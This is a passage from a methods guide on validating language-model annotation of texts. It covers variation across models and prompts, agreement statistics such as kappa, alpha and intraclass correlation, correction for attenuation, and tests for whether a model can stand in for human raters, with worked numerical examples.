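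Models A and B rank the speeches identically, but B's scores are 30 points higher. If a researcher calls every speech above 45 populist, no speeches qualify under A's scores and three qualify under B's. If the researcher scored last year's speeches with A and this year's with B, populism would seem to have risen sharply. Models A and C have the same average score, but their rank correlation is 0, so their rankings of the speakers by populism would be unrelated.

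The difference between A and B matters if a study uses cutoffs, reports averages or combines data from several models, but not if it only correlates scores with something else and one model scores everything. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four models rated the empathy and helpfulness of replies in mental health conversations. The researchers used intraclass correlations, which measure agreement among several raters. The version that ignores differences in level ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and the version that counts them ranged from 0.29 to 0.74.

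Averaging the scores of several models helps much more with rankings than with levels. Let T be the share of variation that comes from the transcripts, M the share from models scoring higher or lower overall, and R the residual. For an average over seven models, Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated two reliabilities:

- for rankings, T / (T + R/7)
- for levels, T / (T + M/7 + R/7)

M drops out of the first formula because a model that adds the same amount to every call's score doesn't change the order of the calls. For uncertainty, T was 20.9%, M was 62.3% and R was 16.9%, so the reliability of the ranking is 20.9 / (20.9 + 2.4), or 0.90, and the reliability of the levels is 20.9 / (20.9 + 8.9 + 2.4), or 0.65.

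Ten of the thirteen measures reached a reliability of 0.80 for rankings, but only five did for levels. Integrity reached 0.76 for rankings and 0.51 for levels, and the counting task reached only 0.49 and 0.22. A researcher can also use the first formula to choose the number of models. Reaching 0.80 for rankings takes at least 4R/T models, which means one for sentiment and nine for integrity.

Averaging the models' scores can't remove an error that the models share. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three models from different companies rated signs of ADHD in written narratives, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.90. The researchers still compared the models' ratings of a sample of 20 narratives with ratings by human experts, because a shared bias might have produced the agreement.

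### Moving to a newer version

Boustanifar and Mansouri chose cheap models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, because researchers with large collections tend to use them. These models are now old, and their results probably exaggerate how much current models disagree. To check, Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls on three measures with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The rank correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the counting task.

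The newer models' scores also agreed more closely with those of a program that applies the counting rule directly. The correlation with the program rose from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI's models and from 0.44 to 0.65 for Google's, so on this task the models became more accurate as well as more similar to each other. Still, 0.61 is low for a task with an explicit rule, and two companies can't represent the whole market.

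When a new version of a model comes out midway through a project, researchers need to know whether its scores are comparable with the earlier ones. They can check by scoring the same few hundred texts with both versions while the old one is still available, and comparing the levels of the scores as well as the rankings. If the levels differ, it is safest to rescore the whole collection with one version.

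A model can also change without getting a new name. *Jagged competencies* ran the same prompts on the same texts with ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral for fifteen weeks and found that the three differed significantly in consistency. Anyone collecting scores over a long period can copy this design by rescoring a fixed set of texts every few weeks.

### Why scoring more texts doesn't help

A large collection can make these problems harder to see. Suppose a researcher uses one prompt to estimate the average populism of a set of speeches. The speeches' scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the choice of prompt typically moves the average up or down by 3 points. With 100 speeches, the usual standard error is 20/√100, or 2 points, but the true uncertainty, including the prompt, is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. With 10,000 speeches, the usual standard error shrinks to 0.2, but the true uncertainty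 is still about 3. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the prompt would contain the average over all reasonable prompts about 72% of the time in the smaller study and about 10% in the larger one.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran a simulation that varied the prompt, the model and the temperature. The usual 95% interval contained the right answer 42% of the time in the smallest samples and 7% in the largest. The remedy is to average over several prompts and models and include the variation between them when calculating the interval.

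The largest source of variation depends on the task. Messing had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to 141 hazardous requests were safe, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight reruns. The largest part of the variation, 44%, came from models disagreeing about particular answers, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The five prompts were quite similar, so the figure for wording is probably too low. When models rated the conservatism of texts from 1 to 5, 72% of the variation came from real differences between texts, close to the figure for sentiment in the earnings calls. MLCommons, the organization behind the safety test, paid Messing's salary for this work.

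Messing also compared the models with nine people who had judged whether 50 chatbot answers about state institutions favored one country over another. With a single choice of prompt, model and temperature, agreement with the majority of the nine ranged from 66% to 84% and averaged 77.7%. Averaging over models and temperatures gave 80% agreement, and 73% of the single choices did worse. The gain is modest, but a researcher without human labels can't tell which single choices would do better. The models were less accurate on answers where their judgments varied more (a correlation of −0.68), so texts with widely varying judgments are the obvious ones to check by hand.

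A pilot can cover all of this cheaply. With 200 texts, five identical runs, five paraphrases, two models from other companies and one older version come to thirteen passes, or 2,600 requests. If money is short, it makes sense to cut the identical runs first. Messing found that extra identical runs did almost nothing to reduce the error in a test with multiple-choice questions, while adding questions and prompts did reduce it.

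### What to record

A paper that names only "Claude" or "GPT-6" doesn't identify the instrument. Other researchers need the full model identifier, the service that supplied the model, the dates of the runs, and the exact prompt and texts. They also need the temperature and reasoning settings, with a note of any settings the service rejected or ignored. If the researcher ran the model on dedicated hardware, they also need the model file, the software version and its settings, and the type of graphics processor. When Suzuki repeated 776 assessments on a different processor with the same software, 34 labels changed.

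The paper should also report how many runs the researcher did, how the researcher combined them, and how unusable answers were handled. Boustanifar and Mansouri, for example, report that they couldn't read a score from 98 of 177,086 answers, mostly because Meta's model ran out of space, and that they treated those scores as missing. They also recommend that researchers justify their choice of model and report results from a second company's model.

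Every raw answer is worth keeping, including those that were averaged. Companies withdraw hosted models at a few months' notice, and after that nobody can repeat the measurement. With the stored answers and the original texts, other researchers can at least recalculate the scores, or have a newer model score the same texts and see how far its answers differ.

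## Calculating agreement and reading the number

Once a validation sample has both model scores and human ratings, the researcher needs a statistic to measure how well the two agree. In the published work that Desai and colleagues audited, researchers mostly used the percentage of matching labels or a measure of association such as the Pearson correlation. Either can be high even when the scores are useless for the study. The right statistic depends on whether the scores are numbers or categories, and on how the researcher will use them.

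### Scores on a scale

Suppose people and a model each rate six emails for politeness from 0 to 10, with these invented results.

| Email | People | Model | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Fourth | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Fifth | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Sixth | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | +3 |

The ordinary, or Pearson, correlation r is s_xy / (s_x × s_y), where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings and s_xy is their covariance, the average product of each email's distances from the two means. The rank, or Spearman, correlation applies the same formula to ranks. For these emails both correlations are 0.97, even though the model rated every email too high on politeness.

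Calculating both the Pearson and Spearman correlations is useful because a gap between them shows where on the scale the agreement lies. Conde and colleagues explain that a higher Pearson correlation means the agreement depends largely on items at the ends of the scale, while a higher Spearman correlation means the agreement is mainly in the middle, with some deviant items at the extremes.

The simplest way to detect the problem with the emails is to subtract the human score from the model's score for each one. The mean error is +3 points, and the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, is also 3. The two differ when errors cancel. A model that scored half the emails 3 points too high and the rest 3 points too low would have a mean error of 0 and a mean absolute error of 3.

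Lin's concordance correlation coefficient combines the correlation and the difference in level in one number:

2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (difference between the means)²)

For the emails this is 2 × 3.83 / (4.67 + 3.33 + 9), or 0.45. The coefficient equals r when the two sets of ratings have the same mean and spread, and is closer to zero otherwise. Subtracting 3 from every model score would raise it to 0.96.

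The intraclass correlation is similar and can handle more than two raters. Its two common versions, consistency and absolute agreement, are Boustanifar and Mansouri's formulas for rankings and levels, applied to a single rater instead of an average of seven models. Consistency is T / (T + R), and absolute agreement is T / (T + M + R). For the emails, T is 4.6, M is 4.47 and R is 0.2, so consistency is 0.96 and absolute agreement is 0.50. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when they differ, because a gap is a sign of systematic bias.

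A study that uses a cutoff needs absolute agreement. If a score of 6 or more counts as polite, two emails in the table are polite by the human ratings and five by the model's.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found the same problem in real data. American workers had rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson had 33 combinations of model and prompting method score 4,501 of these answers. All 33 combinations were better than chance at putting pairs of answers in the right order. But the workers gave 7 or more to 61.1% of the answers, while the combinations did so for between 3.0% and 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7's scores averaged 3.2 points below the workers' and one fine-tuned model's averaged 1.2 points above, yet both models put about 60% of pairs in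 the right order.

A small mean error doesn't guarantee an accurate share of texts above a cutoff either. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest mean error of the 33, at only 0.12 points too high. But its scores were bunched near the cutoff, and it accepted 78.4% of the answers. A researcher who plans to report the share above a cutoff should therefore check that share directly.

### Categories

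For labels such as "riot" or "not a riot", accuracy is the percentage of texts on which the model and the reference label match. Suppose 50 of 1,000 news reports describe a riot. A model that labels every report "not a riot" is 95% accurate. A second model finds 30 of the 50 riots and wrongly flags 40 other reports. It misses 20 riots, so it makes 60 errors in total and is 94% accurate, even though the first model finds no riots at all.

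| Statistic | Never answers "riot" | Finds 30 of the 50 riots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| F1 for riots | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reports that describe riots (30 of 70), with recall, the share of riot reports that the model flags (30 of 50). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A paper should give F1 for the rare category, because F1 for "not a riot" is about 0.97 for both models.

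Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. The second model labels 7% of reports "riot", and 5% of the reference labels are "riot". They would agree by chance on 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.95, or 88.7% of reports. Observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.47.

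Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and unordered categories, it is usually close to kappa, and here it is also 0.47. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered ratings, where it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Weighted versions of kappa also count near misses as partial agreement, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted statistics for any ordered scale.

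Correcting for chance can change how good a result looks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a standard set of human comparisons. They warn that a model with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people had called ties and the kappa apparently includes them. If both figures described the same comparisons, chance agreement would have to be about 70%, which is implausibly high for labels that the paper describes as balanced between the first answer, the second and a tie.

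Kappa can also be misleadingly low. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of summary form, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and all of them were within one point. Nearly all the ratings were in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was high, and a few mismatches were enough to make kappa negative. Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to imbalance between categories. But when nearly every text belongs to one category, the sample contains little evidence about whether the model can tell the categories apart. Getting that evidence requires labeling more texts from the rare categories, whichever statistic is used.

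*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement. Publishing the table of counts, with the human labels in the rows and the model's in the columns, is even better because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it.

### What varies in the sample

A correlation depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how accurate the scores are. Suppose a model's scores equal the human ratings plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is 20/√(20² + 10²), or 0.89. In a sample of similar texts, where the ratings have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 5/√(5² + 10²), or 0.45, although the errors are the same size, an effect called restriction of range.

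By contrast, a sample made up of two very different groups inflates the correlation. Suppose half of a set of speeches come from a populist party and have an average human rating of 80 for populism, and half come from a mainstream party and average 20. Within each party, the ratings have a standard deviation of 10. The model's scores have the same averages and spread as the human ratings, but within each party the two are unrelated. The variance between the parties is 30², or 900, and the variance within them is 100. The correlation over all the speeches is therefore 900/1,000, or 0.90, even though the model only distinguishes one party from the other. Scores for US senators are an obvious place to check for this.

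The solution is to calculate the correlation within each group as well, and to report the mean absolute error with it, because restriction of range lowers the correlation but not the error. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats agreement within narrow bands of the score as uninformative for this reason. That makes sense when the bands are defined by the score. But if a study is about differences between members of one party, a low correlation within the party is a serious problem even if restriction of range fully explains it.

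The same model output can correlate strongly or weakly with human ratings, depending on which comparison the researcher makes. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models how appropriate people in each of 90 societies would find 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, and compared the answers with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The correlations averaged 0.83 to 0.87 across the scenarios within one society, but 0.23 to 0.33 across the societies for one scenario. The models predicted well which behaviors are generally acceptable, but they predicted poorly where a given behavior is more acceptable, which is what a researcher comparing cultures would need.

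Pooling ratings of several attributes can inflate agreement in a similar way. If everyone rates grammar high and originality low, the difference between the two attributes counts as agreement. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human raters' weighted kappa was 0.59 when all dimensions were combined, higher than the average for the separate dimensions.

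Averaging scores within groups of texts usually raises correlations too, because random errors cancel. Say politicians' true average populism has a standard deviation of 10, and the human and model scores for each speech vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation across single speeches is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.20. If the researcher averages 25 speeches per politician, the variance of 400 falls to 16 and the correlation rises to 100/116, or 0.86. The higher correlation is good evidence for a study that compares politicians, but hardly any evidence that the model can identify a politician's most populist speech.

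Agreement on averages can also fall while agreement on single items rises. Lyu and Thompson showed one fine-tuned model some examples and had it score all the workers' answers to a task together instead of separately. Its rank correlation with the workers rose from 0.21 to 0.26 across single answers, but its correlation with their average score for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The new scores mostly ranked answers to the same task against each other, so they contained less information about whether one task's answers were better than another's. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of tasks and workers. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement at the level they plan to analyze.

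### Allowing for noisy human ratings

Random error in the human ratings lowers the correlation just as random error in the model's scores does. Researchers call the effect attenuation. To estimate its size, they first need the reliability of a single rater, which is roughly the average correlation between two raters. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

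k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the reliability of a single rater is 0.44, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.44 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 0.70.

Suppose the model's scores correlate 0.62 with that average, and repeated runs give the model a reliability of 0.95. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) describes Charles Spearman's 1904 correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The estimated correlation if neither set of scores had any random error is therefore 0.62/√(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.76. Even a perfect match between the underlying scores would have produced an observed correlation of only about 0.82, so 0.62 is better than it looks. The same model would be expected to reach about 0.49 with a single rater and about 0.70 with ten.

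The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If the raters and the model both take sarcasm literally, their shared mistakes raise the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. If shared mistakes account for 0.10 of the 0.62, they account for 0.12 of the 0.76. Measures can share mistakes even when their reliability is high. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which studies measurements taken from trained neural networks, notes that two scores from the same training run share that run's errors and recommends correlating scores from different runs. Researchers who correlate a model's populism and anger scores can likewise collect them in separate requests.

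The corrected figure also estimates the correlation for scores without random measurement error, which researchers don't have. The less reliable a measure is, the more the correction raises its correlation. In Eriksson and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 had a lower average correlation across societies than GPT-5 (0.24 against 0.27). Its repeated answers were also less reliable (0.59 against 0.77), so after correction its correlation was slightly higher (0.33 against 0.32). The correction doesn't remove the noise from the answers a researcher would use.

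For this reason, correcting only for unreliability in the human ratings is often more useful. In the earlier example, this gives 0.62/√0.70, or 0.74, an estimate of how well the model's actual scores would correlate with the average scores of a very large number of similar raters. Papers should always report the uncorrected correlation too.

The correction fails when reliability is very low. Lyu and Thompson estimated the reliability of the workers' average scores for occupations at 0.093. Dividing the earlier correlation of 0.25 by √0.093 would raise it to about 0.82. If the true reliability were 0.06, the result would exceed 1, which no correlation can. In *Measured or Real?*, the standard correction produced impossible values for 70 of 100 classes of images. When human ratings are this unreliable, the only real solution is to collect more of them.

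### Uncertainty and thresholds

A correlation from a small sample is a rough estimate. For an observed correlation of 0.62, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.73 with 100 texts and 0.56 to 0.68 with 400. Correcting for attenuation shifts the interval upward and widens it. With 100 texts, the corrected correlation of 0.76 has an interval of about 0.59 to 0.89, even treating the two reliabilities as known exactly.

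The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for almost any of these statistics. The researcher draws texts at random from the validation sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the texts come in clusters, such as ten paragraphs from each speech, the researcher should draw whole speeches, because paragraphs from the same speech are not independent. Eriksson and colleagues found that the differences between societies in GPT-5's estimates were 49% as large as those in the survey. The interval was 42% to 57% when they resampled scenarios, but 38% to 62% when they resampled the 15 behaviors they had used to build the scenarios.

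Many papers describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial" using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, but James notes that not all researchers accept its cutoffs. No cutoff could suit every task, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. In the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, human raters' average alpha was 0.61 in the seven where they agreed more and 0.28 in the other seven. Excluding one weak model, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 in the first group and from 0.29 to 0.44 in the second. An alpha of 0.44 would be below average for a human rater in the first group and well above average in the second.

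*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about accuracy, F1 and correlation, and proposes testing the model against individual human raters instead. For published ratings, the natural comparison is another set of human ratings. Conde and colleagues' model estimates of word familiarity correlated 0.8 with human ratings, which looks better given that two human datasets correlated 0.79 with each other.

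Comparing a language model with a crude method also helps in interpreting its score. Lyu and Thompson trained a simple statistical model on 36,649 worker ratings, using only the words in each answer. It put 64.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with 65.8% for the best language model. The simple model had far more training data from these workers, but the comparison still makes 65.8% much less impressive.

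The agreement required also depends on the intended use. A correlation of 0.6 may be enough to find speeches worth reading, but it is far too low for deciding which patients need treatment.

### Subgroups and systematic error

A good overall figure can hide an error that would ruin a particular study. Suppose people rate men's and women's speeches as equally angry on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A model reproduces these ratings exactly, except that it adds 5 points for women and subtracts 5 for men. If half the speeches are by women, the model's mean error is 0 and its correlation with the human ratings is 0.97. But a study of gender and anger that used the model's ratings would wrongly find women's speeches 10 points angrier on average than men's.

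To check whether errors differ between groups, researchers can calculate the mean error for each group the study will compare. Each group needs enough texts for a precise estimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 texts give the group's mean error only to within about 5 points. Comparing correlations between groups is less useful, because a narrower range of scores can lower one group's correlation even if its errors are no larger.

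Eriksson and colleagues found that all four models had smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the United Nations' development index. But the survey answers from these societies were also more typical and varied more across scenarios. After the researchers accounted for both differences, most or all of the relationship disappeared, so the models may not have learned less about the other societies. The estimates were still less accurate for less developed societies, which matters to anyone using them.

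Agreement can also be calculated for different groups of raters. Omar and colleagues point out that a model can agree well with raters overall while disagreeing with a smaller group of them. A study of offensive language might therefore compare the model separately with older and younger raters.

Systematic error can also depend on the score. A plot of the errors will show whether the model rates low-scoring texts too high and high-scoring texts too low, as most models did with the populist speeches in Jung and colleagues' study. Each error is best plotted against the average of the human and model scores. If the horizontal axis shows only the human rating, noise in that rating can produce the same pattern, because the texts with the highest ratings include some that raters happened to overrate. Even an unbiased model will then seem to score the top-rated texts too low.

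Other plots can show whether a model's judgments depend on features that should make no difference, such as a text's length or its position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed models each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased model would have chosen each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were almost perfectly consistent when they repeated a judgment, but they chose the answer in one position 62.5% and 69.2% of the time, respectively.

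If the error is regular, the researcher can use some of the human ratings to adjust the model's scores and the rest to check the result. Lyu and Thompson did this and removed almost all of the mean error. But when they applied the cutoff of 7 to the adjusted scores, the share of acceptable answers was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Adjusting the probability that an answer would be acceptable reduced that error to 0.1 points or less. Ignoring the models and using the workers' average acceptance rate for every answer also reduced it to 0.1 points or less, so matching the overall share is not evidence that a model can tell which answers are acceptable.

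## Deciding whether a model can replace a human rater

People agree much more on some tasks than on others, so the fairest standard for a model is how well people agree with one another on the same texts. Researchers call this the human ceiling. If two trained readers' ratings correlate at 0.5, a model that correlates 0.5 with either of them is doing about as well as a person. Three procedures apply this standard, either as a comparison or as a formal test, and all of them need several people to rate each text.

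### Leaving out one rater at a time

In the simplest procedure, the researcher correlates each rater's ratings with the average of the other raters' ratings. The mean of these correlations shows how well a typical rater agrees with the rest. The researcher then correlates the model's scores with the human average and compares the result with that mean.

Asirvatham and colleagues did this for 23 variables. Two were the formality of 11,274 English sentences and the politeness of 10,956 messages from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The other 21 were indicators from Varieties of Democracy, such as freedom of religion, which the models scored from memory. People often disagreed widely. Five people's formality ratings for one sentence from a news story ranged from 17 to 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

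GPT-5 matched the human average better than a typical person did on 13 variables and worse on 3, with no detectable difference on the other 7. Its rank correlation was 0.52 for politeness, against 0.45 for a typical person, and 0.75 for formality, against 0.83. Across the 21 democracy indicators it averaged 0.71, against 0.57. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse than the experts on all 21.

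These results suggest that GPT-5 is about as good as one typical rater on most of these variables. Asirvatham and colleagues also conclude that its correlations are close to the highest achievable, but this doesn't follow, because the "human ceiling" is a typical rater's score rather than a maximum. If five equally good raters of politeness make independent errors, and each correlates 0.45 with the average of the other four, then any two of them correlate about 0.31. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the average of all five a reliability of about 0.69, so a perfect measure of what the raters have in common would correlate √0.69, or about 0.83, with that average. GPT-5's correlation of 0.52 is better than a typical person's but far below 0.83.

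Models can match an average human rating better than individual people do, partly because their ratings contain little random noise. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings reflects a judgment that all the raters share, and the other half is random, from causes such as lapses of attention. Each person's ratings then correlate √0.5, or 0.71, with the shared judgment. A model has no lapses of attention, but it might misunderstand the concept so badly that half the variation in its scores is unrelated to the shared judgment. Its scores would still correlate 0.71 with that judgment, the same as a typical person's.

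The tie would disappear if the researcher used more raters. Averaging five people's ratings cancels much of their random error and raises the correlation with the shared judgment to 0.91. Averaging five runs of the model would leave the correlation at 0.71, because the model would make the same mistakes every time. A model that matches one person may therefore be a poor replacement for a panel of five.

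### Accuracy across a thousand tasks

Asirvatham and colleagues built a benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, to test GPT models on a wider range of tasks. They started with about 317,000 text datasets, kept those with human labels and open licenses, and then used GPT to find the ones that were complete and had labels for whole documents. After downloading and cleaning, 338 remained. These yielded 1,141 yes-or-no tasks of up to 200 texts each, such as deciding whether a newspaper article is about sports.

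GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on an average of 81% of the texts in a task, compared with 65% for the much older GPT-3.5. Its median agreement was 85%, but it fell below 71% on a quarter of the tasks and rose above 95% on another quarter. At the tenth percentile of tasks, the leading models' accuracy was around 50% or a little higher, about the same as flipping a coin.

Some of the low scores may come from errors in the human labels or in the definitions, which the researchers generated automatically from each dataset's context. The benchmark also has only one consensus label for each text, so it can't show how well a typical person would have done. An accuracy of 71% might be very good for detecting irony but would be very poor for recognizing sports articles.

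Asirvatham and colleagues still conclude from these results that researchers can often do without comprehensive manual validation, although they recommend checking a few texts. The spread between tasks is a good reason to check more, because a researcher with a new task can't tell in advance whether it belongs with the top quarter or the bottom quarter. Having three people label a hundred texts takes fairly little work and would help show which.

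### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. They recommend at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts. In this invented example, Ann, Bo, Cy and a model label messages as "rude" or "fine", and the researcher leaves out Ann.

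| Message | Ann | Bo | Cy | Model | Ann's score | Model's score | Closer to Bo and Cy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | rude | rude | rude | rude | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Second | fine | rude | rude | rude | 0 | 1 | model |
| Third | rude | rude | fine | fine | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| Fourth | fine | fine | fine | rude | 1 | 0 | Ann |
| Fifth | rude | fine | fine | fine | 0 | 1 | model |

The table shows alignment scores. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is based on the distance from the remaining raters' ratings, with the sign reversed so that a higher score is still better.

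The advantage probability is the share of messages on which one side's alignment score is at least as high as the other's. The model's is 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and Ann's is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. The two add up to more than 1 because ties count for both sides.

Five messages are too few for a reliable result, so suppose the three people label 100. They all agree on 50, and one person dissents on each of the other 50. The model disagrees with the unanimous label on 10 messages and sides with the majority on 40 of the split ones. With three raters and two labels, the model agrees with the remaining two raters more than the omitted person does only when that person was the lone dissenter and the model sided with the majority. The omitted person agrees with them more than the model does only when all three people agreed and the model chose the other label.

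| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Equal | Model's advantage probability | Person's advantage probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 14 | 10 | 76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.003 |
| Bo | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.032 |
| Cy | 18 | 10 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.82 | below 0.001 |

The p-values already include a cost allowance, written ε. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues let it do slightly worse. They suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The example uses 0.1, so the model's advantage probability has to be significantly higher than the person's minus 0.1. Against Bo, the model's 0.90 has to be significantly higher than 0.82.

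A paired t-test checks this. Each message counts as 1 if the person was closer, −1 if the model was closer, and 0 if they were equal. With d for the average of these values, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of messages, the statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

For Bo, d is 0.02 and s is 0.426, so t is (0.02 − 0.1) / 0.0426, or −1.88, which gives the p-value of 0.032. When there are fewer than 30 texts, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

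Three tests give the model three chances to win by luck, so the researcher corrects for this with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a stricter limit than the usual 0.05. With three raters, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The p-values for Cy and Ann are within their limits, but Bo's p-value of 0.032 is above the 0.027 limit, although it would have counted as significant without the correction.

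The model has therefore beaten two of the three people, a winning rate of 0.67, and it passes because the test requires at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues recommend choosing between models by their average advantage probabilities, because the winning rate doesn't reflect how large each win was. This model's average is 0.90.

The result depends heavily on the allowance. With an allowance of zero, the model in the example wouldn't have beaten anyone. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values with four models on their own datasets, nearly all the models passed with allowances above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. The suggested values reflect cost as well as accuracy. Experts get the largest allowance because they are expensive, so a model can fall further short of experts than of crowd workers and still pass. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that a researcher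 can reasonably justify, but it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

They tested six models from 2024, all since surpassed, on ten datasets. For nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. Results also varied between attributes of the same items. Every model they tested on images of skin lesions passed on color, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A researcher who measures several attributes should therefore run a separate test for each.

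### When different people label different texts

The alternative annotator test requires the same few people to label many of the same texts. Crowdsourced data often don't meet this condition, because hundreds of workers may label only a few texts each, and many published datasets don't identify the raters. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues published the AltRA-Test, which requires at least three human labels for each text but doesn't depend on who gave them.

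The researcher draws a bootstrap sample of the texts, picks three human labels at random for each one, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the labels agree. The researcher then replaces one of the three labels for each text with the model's label and calculates alpha again. Omar and colleagues repeated this 300 times for each model and dataset.

The model may lower alpha by up to a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 when the model is included. If the human alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. The model passes if the drop in alpha stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because it can show that the model isn't worse than a person by more than the margin, but not that it is better.

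The margin lets the model disagree with people slightly more than the 10% figure suggests, because only two of the three pairs of labels include the model. If the model uses each label as often as people do, a 10% increase in the panel's disagreement means that the model disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other. For example, if two people typically give different labels to 20% of the texts, a model that differs from a person on just under 23% could still pass, given enough texts.

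Omar and colleagues chose the margin using simulations in which they knew the right answers. With 200 texts, the test passed 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 texts, it passed 88% of the more accurate models. The test did better than the alternative annotator test and another earlier method in the simulations where all three could be applied.

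They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using each model only on the kinds of data it could process. This made 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs passed, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, 95 passed, or 47%. The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying up to five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

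The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. With the default prompt, every model tested on restaurant reviews passed at predicting their star ratings. No model passed at rating persuasiveness, hate speech, loneliness or the quality of image captions. Some failures were much worse than others. For loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, and including the best model's labels lowered it to 0.61. For image captions, Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered alpha only from 0.87 to 0.85, but it still failed because people agreed so closely that the margin was just 0.013.

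Including the model's label raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. The model may have been a better rater than a typical person in those cases, but agreement alone can't prove it. One dataset of labeled photographs came with independent correct answers, which allowed a direct check of accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, who was right 94% of the time. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a clear right answer, but it may not apply to judging persuasiveness, which is very different from recognizing a truck in a photograph.

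### What a pass means

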